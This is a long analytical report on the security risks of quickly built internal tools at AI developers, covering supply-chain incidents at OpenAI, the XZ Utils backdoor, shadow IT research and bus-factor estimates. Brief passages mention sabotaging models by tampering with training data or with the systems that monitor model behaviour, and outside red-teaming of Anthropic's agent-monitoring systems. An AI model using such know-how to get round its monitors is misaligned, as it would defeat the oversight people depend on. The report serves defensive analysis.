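# Security risks of quickly built, thinly maintained tools inside AI developers

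## What is being claimed, and the terms it rests on

Staff at companies that develop AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build internal tools for themselves and their colleagues, including dashboards, scripts that tidy data, plugins, and programs that launch AI agents. An engineer can now describe such a tool to a coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and fixes programs on request) and have it working in an afternoon. Each new tool may give an attacker another way into the company. The *model weights*, the trained numbers that make up an AI model, are among the most valuable things an attacker could steal, because anyone who copies them can run the model. There is very little direct public evidence of how much danger the new tools add.

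### One dashboard

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI company wants a page that shows which training runs stalled overnight. She describes it to a coding agent, looks at the result, and asks for two changes. By five o'clock, a dozen colleagues have bookmarked the page. She hasn't read most of the code, and nobody else has read any of it.

The agent wrote only a small part of the code that now runs. To draw charts and fetch data, it added *dependencies*, outside code that a program installs and runs as part of itself, and those have dependencies of their own. They come from a *package registry*, a public service such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python) where companies and hobbyists publish code. Each dependency runs with the dashboard's permissions. If someone takes over one of these dependencies and publishes a malicious version, the dashboard can run it even if the engineer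 hasn't changed any code. This is a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches its victims through software or suppliers they already trust.

The dashboard gets from her laptop to her colleagues through a *build pipeline* (often called CI/CD), a series of automated steps that test, package, sign and publish software, usually every time somebody changes the code. The dashboard also needs a *secret*, meaning a password, key or token that lets whoever holds it use a system. Hers is a token for the system that schedules training runs. The agent may have written it straight into the code, or she may have saved time by giving the dashboard her own token, which can start and stop runs as well as list them. Her choice of token largely determines the tool's *reach*, meaning everything an attacker could get to after taking over that one tool.

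If the dashboard becomes a desktop app, the pipeline will need one more secret, a *code-signing certificate*. The company signs each release with it so that users' computers can check that the app came from the company. An attacker with the certificate could pass off malware as the company's own.

These parts combined in an incident on March 31, 2026, after attackers had compromised Axios, a widely used software library. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), a pipeline that signs the company's Mac applications, including ChatGPT Desktop, downloaded and ran the malicious version while the pipeline had access to the signing certificate. OpenAI concluded that the malware probably failed to steal the certificate, partly because of the order and timing of the steps, but replaced the certificate anyway and gave Mac users until May 8 to update. The cause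 was a misconfiguration. The pipeline referred to one component by a movable label instead of an exact version, and it had no *minimum release age*, a setting that blocks any package version younger than a chosen age. The incident is good evidence that a bad dependency can run with access to a valuable secret, but it isn't evidence that small, neglected tools are riskier, because this pipeline signs OpenAI's main desktop apps.

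The last term is *attack surface*, which the glossary of the US standards institute NIST defines as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, affect the system or take data out. Accounts that can be misused also count, because an attacker can get past the boundary with a stolen login as well as through a flaw. The dashboard's attack surface includes its web address, dependencies, pipeline and token.

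### Five premises

The worry about tools like the dashboard is an argument in several steps, which need separate evidence:

1. Staff at AI developers now make many small tools quickly, often outside the usual process.
2. Many of these tools have one owner and no second reader.
3. Such code carries more exploitable flaws and exposed secrets than reviewed code.
4. Attackers do come in through dependencies, build pipelines and leaked keys.
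5. The tools hold, or can reach, access worth stealing.

The fourth is the easiest to support, and the Axios compromise already supplies a case.

For the first claim, the available figures measure something slightly different. TechRadar's *Are we vibe coding our way to a new legacy crisis?*, an opinion piece from August 2026, reports Anthropic's finance chief as saying that the company's own AI now writes over 90% of its code. That figure doesn't show how many tools were built, and much of the code may go through ordinary review. *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), from the news site Axios, comes closer to a count of tools. The security firm Red Access told Axios that it had found 380,000 publicly accessible assets that people had made with four popular building services, about 5,000 of them containing sensitive corporate data. This is *shadow IT*, systems that staff adopt or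 build without the knowledge or approval of the IT and security teams, and the companies were of every kind, not just AI developers. An engineer at an AI developer would be less likely to leave a dashboard open to the whole internet, but the access token her dashboard uses would probably be more valuable to an attacker.

Nobody outside the companies can check the second premise, that many tools have one owner and no second reader. Engineers sometimes measure this risk by a project's *bus factor*, the smallest number of people whose departure would leave nobody able to maintain it, which is one for the dashboard.

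The third premise is a comparison, and the evidence often covers only one side of it. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited 200 publicly deployed applications that AI agents had written almost entirely, and found at least one vulnerability in 91% of them. Without the same audit of 200 carefully reviewed applications, that figure doesn't show how much worse the AI-built ones are. These were also public web applications, which face far more strangers than an in-house dashboard does.

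Low usage is a separate reason to expect the premise to hold inside AI developers. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the more people use a piece of software, the more of its flaws get found. A new in-house tool has few users, so its flaws remain. The essay offers no data for this. Its author expects AI to help a lot with finding flaws, but guesses that the gap between in-house and popular tools will last at least a couple of years. A counterargument is that an attacker gains more from poisoning a popular library, which gives access to a great many companies at once, than from attacking one in-house tool. But the in-house tool probably installs popular libraries too, so it is exposed to poisoned packages as well as its own undiscovered flaws.

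The fifth premise is that there is access worth stealing, and another OpenAI case supports it. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* describes malware that hit two employees' devices and searched for credentials in the internal code repositories they could open. The company confirmed that the attackers stole a limited amount of credential material, so ordinary staff access did lead to secrets.

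### A modest conclusion and a strong one

People draw two conclusions from these premises. The modest one is that AI developers' attack surface has grown, and the strong one is that model weights are in greater danger than before.

The modest conclusion needs little more than the first premise. If an attack surface is a set of points, more tools will usually mean more points, though a dashboard that replaces three browser plugins may shrink the set. *Implications of the AI security gap* considers a company that swaps its outside packages for in-house versions, which would lower the chance of running blatant malware but add flaws that nobody has found yet. The modest conclusion is still probably true, but it is rather weak, because a page showing the canteen menu counts as much toward the attack surface as a page holding a token for the training cluster.

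A rough calculation, with invented numbers, shows why the strong conclusion asks for more. Say a company has $n$ small tools, attackers take over any given one in a year with probability $p$, and a takeover leads on to the weights with probability $q$. If the takeovers are independent, the chance that attackers get at least one tool is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

and the chance that they get the weights is

$$1-(1-pq)^n$$

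With 500 tools and $p$ at 1%, attackers are more than 99% likely to get a tool. If $q$ is one in a thousand, they have about a 0.5% chance of getting the weights. And if $q$ is zero, because the weights sit behind a barrier that no tool can cross, the chance stays at zero however many dashboards the staff build. (Real takeovers aren't independent. Tools share packages, so one poisoned library can hit fifty of them on the same day. That bunches the break-ins together, but $q$ matters just as much.)

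So the strong conclusion is mostly a claim about $q$, which depends on whether the tool's secrets open any system that stores weights, whether that system requires a second person's approval, and whether anyone would notice the copy leaving. A stolen key is a line of text, whereas the essay puts a model's weights at terabytes and treats tight limits on outgoing network traffic as part of the highest security level for protecting weights defined by the research institute RAND. These obstacles don't make $q$ zero, but a hundred documented thefts of keys could leave the strong conclusion about as well supported as it was before.

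The two OpenAI incidents give the claim little support. In the Axios case, OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or intellectual property, and in the TanStack case, the loss it confirmed was credentials. OpenAI was reporting on itself, though it brought in an outside forensics firm both times. Finding no evidence of theft also doesn't prove that none took place.

The Apollo Research member's essay argues that an attacker who can't steal a model's weights may still be able to sabotage the model by tampering with its training data or with the systems that monitor its behaviour. Companies will find it harder to restrict what comes into the protected network than what goes out, since many experiments need large amounts of outside data. If that's right, a small tool that can write to training data deserves more attention than one that only reads results, even if neither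 can access the weights.

### Four properties that people run together

Much of the discussion depends on the term *vibe coding*, which OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy popularized and writers use in different ways. *When the Vibes Are Off* (Kemper, 2025) uses it to mean accepting AI-generated code without thorough review or manual testing. Deng and colleagues have a similar idea in mind but needed measurable criteria to build their sample. They counted an application as vibe-coded if an AI made the first commit (the first saved change) and at least 90% of the commits and 90% of the lines showed signs of AI authorship. These criteria would include AI code that a developer had read line by line before it was saved, but miss unread AI code that a developer pasted in under her own name. Their 91% figure therefore describes AI-written code, most of which is probably also unreviewed, though the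 criteria don't measure review.

Quickly written, AI-written, unreviewed and unmaintained are four separate properties, and a tool can have any one without the rest. A quickly written tool could be a forty-line script that an engineer writes by hand in an hour, a colleague checks, and the team keeps up to date. An AI-written one could be a billing service that a coding agent spends two months rebuilding while engineers read each change and a team stays on call for it. An unreviewed one could be a statistics package that a researcher writes by hand over a year and updates every week, though no one else ever opens the code. An unmaintained one could be a scheduler that five people built slowly and carefully in 2021, reading each other's work, before a reorganisation split them up. It still runs every night, and no one has fixed the flaws found since then in its old dependencies.

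The hypothetical dashboard is quickly built, AI-written and unreviewed on its first day. It becomes unmaintained when its author changes teams and forgets about it. It is *thinly maintained* at both stages, because the term means that a tool has one owner or none and that no one else reads its changes.

Confusing the four leads people to the wrong evidence, and sometimes to the wrong remedy. According to Deng and colleagues' summary of earlier research, AI models often generate insecure code, but the final result depends heavily on the developers who review it. Skipping review also predates AI, and Kemper points out that people have the same duty to read and test code they copy from elsewhere. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of the security research, excludes maintainability, so evidence about abandoned tools has to come from other work.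 The survey identifies the central risk as the growing authority of AI agents and the limited oversight of what they do. That risk concerns permissions, which can be far too broad even in a well-reviewed agent runner.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is AI-written and plainly isn't abandoned. *VibeGuard* (2026), a paper that proposes a security check for AI-generated code, reports that the product's lead said in late 2025 that Claude Code had written all of his contributions to it. Claude Code later suffered a leak caused by a mistake in the packaging configuration, the settings that decide what goes into a release, and not in the application code. A second reader looking for bugs in the program's logic would have missed it.

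"Unreviewed" has also become harder to define, because the reviewer may be an AI. Kemper wrote in September 2025 that manual review was the only path to secure software. In the audit by Deng and colleagues, published in June 2026, AI agents did the first pass. They produced 11,150 raw reports, including many duplicates and false alarms, which further checks by AI and then by people cut to 1,186 confirmed vulnerabilities. The process took about 128 hours of computing for 200 applications, or under 40 minutes each, so an AI could have reviewed the dashboard on the day it was built.

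### What the public record lacks

No AI developer appears to have published an inventory of its internal tools, though a partial list could exist in some engineering blog. Publishing one is not among the criteria in the usual measures of openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with an average score of about 41. The indicator closest to an inventory covers only the top five "internal products or services" that use the company's model, not everything staff have built.

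*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found no standard procedure for reporting on the models that developers use in-house. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both touch on such use, but neither specifies what companies should make public about it. The paper is about models, and its table of suggested disclosures doesn't include staff-built tools. It does suggest that developers state what proportion of changes to their training pipelines a human expert reviews, which bears on the second premise where that premise matters most.

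Incident notices such as OpenAI's are useful, but they list break-ins without the number of tools or pipelines that attackers could have entered the same way, so nobody can calculate a break-in rate. Outside testing is rare. Charnock and colleagues mention one case in which David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

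Companies have a decent reason not to publish a full inventory of their internal tools, since it would help attackers find targets. For models, Charnock and colleagues propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. The same approach could work for tools. A developer could publish how many internal tools it runs, what share have a second reader and what share hold a credential for the training systems, without naming any of them.

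## Tools that staff build for themselves

The worry about small tools starts from the claim that staff at AI developers now build many of them quickly, and often outside the usual process. The most detailed public evidence on the first part of that claim is in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also ran an automated analysis of 200,000 transcripts of staff using Claude Code, and published the results that December.

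Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done. Their examples included documentation, testing, scaling up projects, experiments too expensive to run by hand, and "nice-to-have tools". Anthropic's example of such a tool is an interactive data dashboard.

The 27% figure is a rough estimate. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked people what share of their work with Claude "wouldn't have happened otherwise", meaning that no one would have done it if Claude hadn't. They chose one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%. Anthropic probably calculated the average using the midpoint of each band, which would count a person who thought Claude had added nothing new as 10%. In that case, the true average could be anywhere from 17% (everyone at the bottom of their band) to 37% (everyone at the top). Respondents also had to guess what would have happened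 without Claude, which is hard.

The figure for new work is also a share of Claude-assisted work only. The same people said they used Claude in 59% of their work, so the new work was about a sixth of everything they did, and only part of it was tools.

Anthropic acknowledges that its sample is biased. The form first asked for respondents' names, so they were telling their employer how useful its product was. About half had answered a post in the company's Slack channels, and the rest had answered direct messages, which 69% of recipients ignored. Enthusiasts probably answered more often, which would raise the 27% figure. But the share of new work may well be higher by now, because Claude Opus 4 was among Anthropic's best models when people filled in the form, and far stronger ones have come out since.

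The transcripts don't depend on anyone's opinion of Claude, but they can't be used to tell how many tools staff built. Anthropic classed 8.6% of Claude Code tasks as "papercut fixes", small annoyances that people usually put off. Some of these fixes produce a tool, such as a terminal shortcut or a page that charts performance, while others only tidy up existing code. The share of tasks that added new features rose from 14.3% in February 2025 to 36.9% in August, and an unknown number of those features were small internal tools. Anthropic's sampling method can only show changes in the mix of tasks, so the total number of tasks might have doubled or stayed the same.

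The alignment and safety team and the post-training team, which trains models further after their initial training, used Claude Code for front-end work (building the parts of a program that people see and click on) more than any other team. They often used it to chart their own data. So at least some of the quick tools appear to be built by people who work closely with the models and whose accounts probably have broad access.

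More than half of the survey's respondents said they could fully hand over no more than 20% of their work, so most of them do supervise Claude. In the interviews, people described checking less when the stakes seem low. One said that throwaway debugging or research code "goes straight to Claude". That is a sensible rule if the worry is a wrong answer, because a bad chart from a throwaway script does little harm. It is a poor rule for security, because a throwaway script that reads training logs needs a working token, and that token is worth as much to a thief as one in a carefully built program.

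### Lawyers, recruiters and researchers

Staff outside engineering also build tools. In Fast Company's *Anthropic's office is surprisingly AI-first, even for an AI company*, Mark Pike, a lawyer at Anthropic, describes building a legal review plugin in one afternoon during a rush of last-minute requests. When a colleague pastes in a draft, Claude compares it with a legal framework that Pike wrote, marks the problems by level of risk, and posts a summary to the legal team in Slack. The lawyers still check everything themselves.

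Pike's plugin looks like a minor security risk. He made it out of text files, prompts and instructions, which he says are open on the code-sharing site GitHub, so it probably installs little outside code and anyone can read how it works. Its permissions are a bigger concern because it handles unpublished drafts and can post to an internal channel. The same article mentions a marketer with no coding background who made a plugin for the design program Figma. It also quotes Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic's Labs group, on how the company turns methods that work into shared, version-controlled "Skills" so that others don't build their own. That should reduce duplication and leave a record of changes.

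OpenAI has newer numbers, but they are less directly about tools that staff build. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed how people use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that nearly everyone inside the company uses it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, adds that use by non-developers grew 137-fold. Growth that large usually means that hardly anyone was using it at the start. Constantin also points out that every figure comes from OpenAI. Johnston, Holtz and their colleagues all worked for the company, some as paid contractors.

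According to Johnston and colleagues, the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many output tokens, the chunks of text that a model writes, in June 2026 as in November 2025. For the median researcher, the multiple was more than 50. Agents are producing far more for staff, but the figures don't show how much of that output is software that somebody will run again. A lawyer could use all those tokens on contract summaries, for example. *The Shift to Agentic AI* also warns that OpenAI is an unusually favourable place for agents, with no limits on how much staff may use them. That makes the company a poor guide for most purposes, but a useful one for this report, which is about AI developers.

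The evidence about actual tools is only anecdotal, though several anecdotes fit the claim closely. OpenAI's *From hypothesis to dashboard in an hour* (2026) describes how the researcher Aidan McLaughlin has Codex turn his hunches about training data into interactive charts. In *How an OpenAI PM uses Codex and image gen at work*, a product manager explains that the team used to open seven or eight dashboards to see how the product was growing, until Codex built one web app that combines them. Such an app is also convenient for an attacker, because it needs access to every source it combines. It may therefore have wider access than any single dashboard it replaced, even if there are fewer places to break into.

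The most useful of these accounts is StaffEng's *A look inside an engineering team @OpenAI with Dylan Vassallo*, the notes to a podcast interview. Vassallo, who manages an engineering team that builds AI tools for OpenAI's HR and recruiting staff, says that HR partners, recruiters and operations staff now turn up with working dashboards they have made themselves. The pattern seems similar outside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that office workers other than engineers make up about 20% of Codex's more than 5 million weekly users, and that they increasingly build small tools that once needed an engineer's help.

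Companies and employees tell these stories out of pride, so the stories don't show how common such tools are. Together with the survey, they make it very likely that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI often build small tools. The most relevant research on whether they do so outside the usual process is the work on shadow IT.

### What counts as shadow IT

*Shadow IT* (Haag and Eckhardt, 2017) defines the term as hardware, software or services that lack the organisation's explicit approval. People confuse several related ideas with shadow IT, and an imaginary finance analyst can illustrate them all.

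When an employee whose job isn't programming writes a forecasting spreadsheet with a few macros, small programs that run inside the spreadsheet, that is *end-user computing*. The term describes who builds the software, whether or not the IT department approves. If the employee writes the macros without the approval the company requires, they are also shadow IT, and Haag and Eckhardt use this example.

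Next, her department commissions its own reporting system. IT knows about it and runs the servers, while the department decides what the system does. Klotz, Kopper and colleagues call this *business-managed IT* in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (2019). The term covers systems that a business unit runs openly, either in agreement with the IT department or by splitting the work with it.

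An employee might paste a customer list into an AI chatbot that her company hasn't approved. Security professionals call this "shadow AI". The data leaves the company as soon as she submits it, but she hasn't created a tool that anyone needs to maintain.

Finally, she uses a coding agent that the company has approved to build a page listing overdue invoices, without thinking to tell IT, so the AI service is approved but the tool isn't. This last situation is the one to expect at an AI developer, where staff can use the company's own models and have little reason to look for unapproved ones.

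Researchers disagree about whether shadow IT has to be secret. Haag and Eckhardt say it can be overt, for example when IT managers know about an unapproved system but tolerate it because forcing people back to the official one would do more harm than good. Kopper, Fuerstenau and colleagues (2018) object that this contradicts the name. They argue that a system is no longer in the shadows once the IT department knows of it and can take it over, leave it alone or share the work. Their distinction is more useful for security, because a team can fix, monitor or switch off an unapproved tool only if it knows the tool exists.

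### Causes, benefits and harms

Klotz and colleagues reviewed 107 academic works published between 2000 and 2018. They reported the percentage of works that mention each cause, benefit or risk, which doesn't measure how often harm occurs. Of these works, 63 used qualitative methods, mostly case studies and interviews, only 16 were quantitative, and 22 had no empirical data.

Official systems that don't do what people need are a cause in 41% of the works, as is poor understanding between the IT department and everyone else. Motivated employees and the example of their peers appear in 30%. Slow IT departments appear in 21%, as does technology that has become easier for non-specialists to use. Coding agents contribute more to this ease of use than spreadsheets did.

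The traditional remedy, improving official systems until nobody needs a substitute, may not work well here. Anthropic's respondents were describing work that nobody would otherwise have done, so many of their tools presumably replace nothing official. There was reason to doubt this remedy even before agents arrived. Klotz and colleagues cite research by Haag and others in which people who also used an unofficial system found the official one just as useful as people who used only the official one.

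Productivity gains and security risks each come up in 33% of the works, and innovation gains come up in 25%. The security evidence is mostly opinion. In one of the studies that Klotz and colleagues cite, 88% of interviewees named security as a drawback. In another, on cloud services, all ten IT managers raised security threats, but only four of the ten business managers were concerned about them. IT managers know more about security and also have an interest in controlling it. Interviews like these show how worried people are, but they don't count the break-ins that began with an unapproved tool.

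Estimates of how common shadow IT is are less reliable than they appear. Haag and Eckhardt write that 80% of end users deploy it, and Klotz and colleagues give the same figure, but both papers took it from the same trade-magazine article, so they amount to one source. *Shadow IT Transformation in the Post Pandemic Digital Workplace*, a review of 67 studies, puts adoption at 30–40% before the pandemic and 41% in 2022, with projections of up to 75% by 2027. These estimates can't all be measuring the same thing, and the change from 30–40% to 41% isn't much of a rise.

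Companies should take seriously Haag and Eckhardt's argument against banning unapproved tools, although they offer it as an expectation for others to test. People often turn to these tools because official systems or rules get in the way of their work. A ban adds another obstacle, and some people will respond by hiding what they do. The company then has about as many unapproved tools as before and knows less about them. Klotz and colleagues also find a complete ban unreasonable in general, but allow that strict prohibition may make sense for critical processes. At an AI developer, the systems that store and train models would surely qualify.

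Researchers have measured one kind of self-built tool much more carefully. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, pooled inspections of 85 working spreadsheets. Most of the inspectors were commercial auditors, who spent several days on each one, and they found errors in 94%. Panko also collected 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. On average, they got 3.9% of cells wrong. That sounds tolerable until the cells feed into one another. If a final figure depends on 25 cells, and errors strike independently, the chance of at least one error is

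$$1-(1-0.039)^{25}\approx 0.63$$

and with 100 cells it is about 98%.

Amateurs don't make errors much more often than professional programmers, who made errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines in the four large sets of industrial code inspections that Panko cites. Software companies that use formal inspection have a team check the code, because a lone inspector finds only 20–40% of the errors in a module. But spreadsheet builders mostly check their own work, and they are far too confident in it. Panko attributes this to people remembering the mistakes they caught and not knowing how many they missed. The same should apply to anyone who tries out a new dashboard, sees sensible numbers and considers it finished.

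*A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* points out that nobody had observed in any detail how people make spreadsheet errors at work, and questions how far laboratory results apply there. The audits did examine real spreadsheets, but a firm that pays an auditor may well choose a spreadsheet it already distrusts. More importantly for this report, a wrong total doesn't give an attacker a way into a company. Spreadsheet research supports the idea that lone builders miss their own mistakes, but it doesn't show how many of those mistakes an attacker could use.

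Spreadsheets also show that companies have long had thousands of unlisted tools made by staff. Panko cites a study of files from the energy company Enron, made available through legal proceedings, which contained 9,120 spreadsheets with formulas and more than 20 million formula cells. Another study found 65,806 spreadsheets on department servers in two organisations. A spreadsheet mostly does nothing until somebody opens it, but a dashboard built by a coding agent can run day and night at a web address, with a stored token and a few hundred packages written by strangers.

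### Apps left open to the web

A tool at a public web address can expose sensitive data. According to a count that Red Access, an Israeli firm, gave Axios in May 2026, about 5,000 (1.3%) of the 380,000 public assets made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify held sensitive corporate data.

Axios checked several of the apps itself. One showed a health company's active clinical trials across the UK, another held a Brazilian bank's internal financial information, and a third contained complete customer service conversations from a British cabinet supplier. Some of the apps went offline after the companies heard about them, which suggests that the companies hadn't meant to publish them. According to the researchers, some of the services made new apps public by default, and search engines then listed many of them.

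Red Access found the apps while researching shadow AI for its customers, and as a security company it has a commercial interest in reporting a large number. The app-building services disputed parts of its account. Replit's chief executive said that public apps are expected to be reachable. Base44 said that Red Access had withheld the addresses it needed to investigate, and that the owners of two of the apps had deliberately made them public. These are fair objections to the 380,000 figure, which includes a couple's plans for a holiday in Belgium. They weaken the 5,000 figure less, although that figure depends on what Red Access considered sensitive.

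The count doesn't give a rate, because nobody has said how many apps on these services are private. An engineer at an AI developer would probably keep a dashboard off the open web, but the recruiters and marketers who now build tools at these companies are more like the people in Red Access's sample. They could realistically expose something through an outside service that makes apps public by default, even if their code has no flaws.

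### Praised by managers, unknown to security

A good objection to applying any of this to AI developers is that shadow IT suggests employees working around a disapproving IT department, while these companies want their staff to build things. Vassallo calls it "an actively good thing", and Pike described his plugin to a magazine. Much of the extra output also goes through the normal channels. Merged pull requests (changes accepted into a shared codebase) per engineer per day rose 67% at Anthropic when its engineers adopted Claude Code, and OpenAI said in December 2025 that Codex reviews every internal pull request. On this view, most of the new tools are at worst business-managed IT, and many are ordinary IT.

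The objection holds for tools that go through a pull request and for tools whose makers have told the right people. It is weaker for other tools, because a company can approve of staff building tools in general without knowing about a particular one. A dashboard that runs on a recruiter's laptop or on an outside service may never have a pull request for Codex to review.

In a hypothetical case, a recruiter at an AI developer asks a coding agent for a page listing the candidates who have waited more than a week for a reply. The page reads the hiring system with her own token, and three teammates start using it. The head of recruiting shows it to the department, congratulates her and tells everyone else to do the same, but nobody in security has heard of the page.

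By Haag and Eckhardt's definition, whether the page is shadow IT depends on whether a department head's praise counts as the organisation's approval, which is debatable. Klotz and colleagues look specifically at the IT department, which doesn't know about the page and hasn't agreed to it, so by their definition it is shadow IT. They also describe shadow IT as hidden, which is unfair to the recruiter, who has hidden nothing. The term still fits the security team's position, because the head of recruiting can't vouch for what the token gives access to. If someone poisons one of the page's packages, the security team won't know to look there, and when the recruiter leaves, nobody will think to cancel the token. Klotz and colleagues also separate systems the IT department knows about from those it doesn't. For unknown systems, it has only general measures such as policies, training and monitoring.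 It has to find a system before it can retire it or give it an owner.

The case would be different if the recruiter put her page on a company hosting service that the security team had designed for staff-built pages. The service puts every page behind the company login, gives it a read-only token that expires, and adds it to a list automatically. Security still wouldn't have looked at her page, but it would have approved in advance everything the page can do, so calling it shadow IT would be a stretch. The distinction depends on whether security's approval covers the tool's access, and a manager's enthusiasm doesn't change that.

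Enthusiasm does help in one way, because people who expect praise have little reason to hide their tools. The spiral that Haag and Eckhardt fear, in which bans lead to secrecy, is therefore less likely to start. Vassallo's team has a channel where people post what they have shipped and how Codex helped. A security engineer who read it every week would have a partial inventory of the team's tools with little effort. If AI developers do have many unseen tools, the more likely cause is that nobody looked for them, which is much easier to fix than concealment.

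Vassallo says OpenAI reviews a tool's security when it "graduates" from a single team to the whole organisation. Reviewers ask whether the tool has only the permissions it needs, how much damage a takeover could do, and who will fix it when it breaks. The review can change a tool's design. One assistant, which helps engineers write performance reviews, needed data from the company's performance management system, but it ran inside an internal site that people can reach over the public internet because new hires need the site before they start. Vassallo's team built a separate service between the site and the performance management system to keep them apart.

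Other safeguards may well cover team-level tools before that point, but a threshold based on the number of users has two weaknesses. First, someone has to notice when a tool crosses it, and the recruiter's page could go from four users to forty through forwarded links without anyone deciding to launch it. Second, the number of users is a poor guide to what a tool can reach. A page that four researchers use to restart training runs would not get the full review that a company-wide holiday calendar would.

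## One maintainer and no second reader

A security review that starts when a tool spreads beyond its first team misses the period when one person owns the tool and perhaps nobody else has read its code. The second premise is that many tools at AI developers are in this position. The companies don't publish figures on this, so the best evidence comes from open-source software, where anyone can see who changed what, and from what Anthropic and OpenAI have written about how they check code.

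### Estimating a bus factor

In 1994, a member of Python's mailing list asked whether the programming language would survive if its creator, Guido van Rossum, disappeared. He had just come back from a meeting where people's main objection to using Python was its dependence on one man. The bus factor puts a number on that worry, but researchers don't agree on how to calculate it. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, start from who wrote which files. For each file, they give every developer a score:

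$$3.293 + 1.098\,F + 0.164\,D - 0.321\,\ln(1+A)$$

For a given developer, $F$ is 1 if they created the file and 0 otherwise, $D$ is the number of changes they have made to it, and $A$ is the number of changes other people have made. A developer counts as an author if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file.

Suppose Ana creates a file and changes it five times, and Ben changes it twice. Ana scores 4.86 and Ben 3.05, so she is the only author. Ben would need to change it five times, as often as Ana, to count as an author too.

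Suppose the tool has eight files, with Ana the sole author of five, Ben of two and Chloe of one. The method removes the person with the most files and checks whether the others still cover at least half. Without Ana, Ben and Chloe cover three of the eight, so the bus factor is one. If Ben had done enough work on two of Ana's files to count as their co-author, he and Chloe would cover five files without her. Removing Ben as well would leave only Chloe's file covered, so the bus factor would be two.

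This method counts edits but not reading. A colleague who read all of Ana's changes and sent half of them back wouldn't raise the bus factor unless she also edited the files herself. If a coding agent wrote the eight files and Ana saved them under her name, the estimate would be one, even if nobody understood the code.

Avelino and colleagues applied the method to 133 popular projects on GitHub. The bus factor was one for 34% of them and two for another 31%. The Linux kernel had the highest, at 57. The results depend a lot on which files count. Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs, scored 250 at first, but only 2 after the researchers left out the thousands of installation recipes that volunteers had contributed.

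The researchers also asked developers whether their project would be in trouble without the people the method had identified. Developers of 24 projects agreed, six partly agreed and 27 disagreed, mostly because they thought somebody else could take over. Two projects had already lost their single main author and survived, though one had left some problems unresolved for a long time. A third, an Android app that GitHub had released and then stopped maintaining, was almost inactive.

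A popular project can survive the loss of its only maintainer by finding a successor among its users, but a dashboard with a dozen users has far fewer candidates.

A newer count, Mockus's *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026), covers far more projects. In 96.5% of its 189.9 million public projects, one person made at least half of the commits, and 84% had only ever had one developer. These figures aren't comparable with the 34%, because Mockus used a different rule and included everything, presumably even homework and weekend experiments. (*Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs* (2025) uses a third rule, which gives a project a bus factor of one if a single author made 80% of its commits.) But a tool built in an afternoon is probably more like the typical project in Mockus's collection than like the Linux kernel, so most staff-built tools very likely have one owner.

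Mockus mainly studied a counting error that also affects counts of second readers. People save code under several names and e-mail addresses. The share of projects that seemed to have more than one developer fell from 36% to 16% after Mockus merged these. When a file appeared to pass from one author to another, the two were the same person 28% of the time. An AI developer searching its records for tools with a second reader could make a similar mistake by counting an engineer and her coding agent as two people.

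### When everything depends on one person

Having one maintainer is a different weakness from having no second reader. The simplest problem is that the maintainer may leave. An AI engineer quoted in *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* (2025) had relied on a data-labelling tool until its developer graduated and "no one maintained it". *Myth* (2024), a paper on the loss of core developers, cites a study of 18 open-source projects in which every core developer took at least one break and 45% stopped contributing for a year or more.

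Attackers can also exploit an exhausted maintainer who stays on. Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils, a compression library that many Linux systems include, without pay. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful, harmless patches in October 2021. The next spring, other accounts, which were probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to hand the project over. Collin replied that health problems had limited his work and that the project was a hobby. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly.

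In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on certain Linux machines without logging in. The release reached test versions of the Linux systems Debian and Fedora. Andres Freund, a developer from outside the project, found the backdoor and warned the public on March 29, five weeks after the release. Debian went back to an older version. Collin says that Jia Tan created and signed both releases that contained the backdoor, and that GitHub suspended both their accounts and restored Collin's on April 2.

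XZ Utils still had no second reader after Jia Tan became its second maintainer. The Intercept (2024) notes that as a co-maintainer, Jia Tan could add code without anyone's approval, so the project had become safer only by the number of maintainers. A second reader might not have helped. Jia Tan hid the harmful code among test files that people don't normally read closely. Collin himself had reworked one of the earlier changes that the backdoor relied on, which looked like an ordinary speed improvement.

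Attackers deceived Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of the JavaScript library Axios, and then impersonated him. Saayman published a post-mortem, which Solar Designer (2026) copied to a public security mailing list in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company invited Saayman to a convincing Slack workspace, with fake profiles of the company's staff and of other open-source maintainers, and then to a video meeting. There he installed what he thought was a missing update. It was malware that gave the attackers control of his computer and of the login he used to publish Axios.

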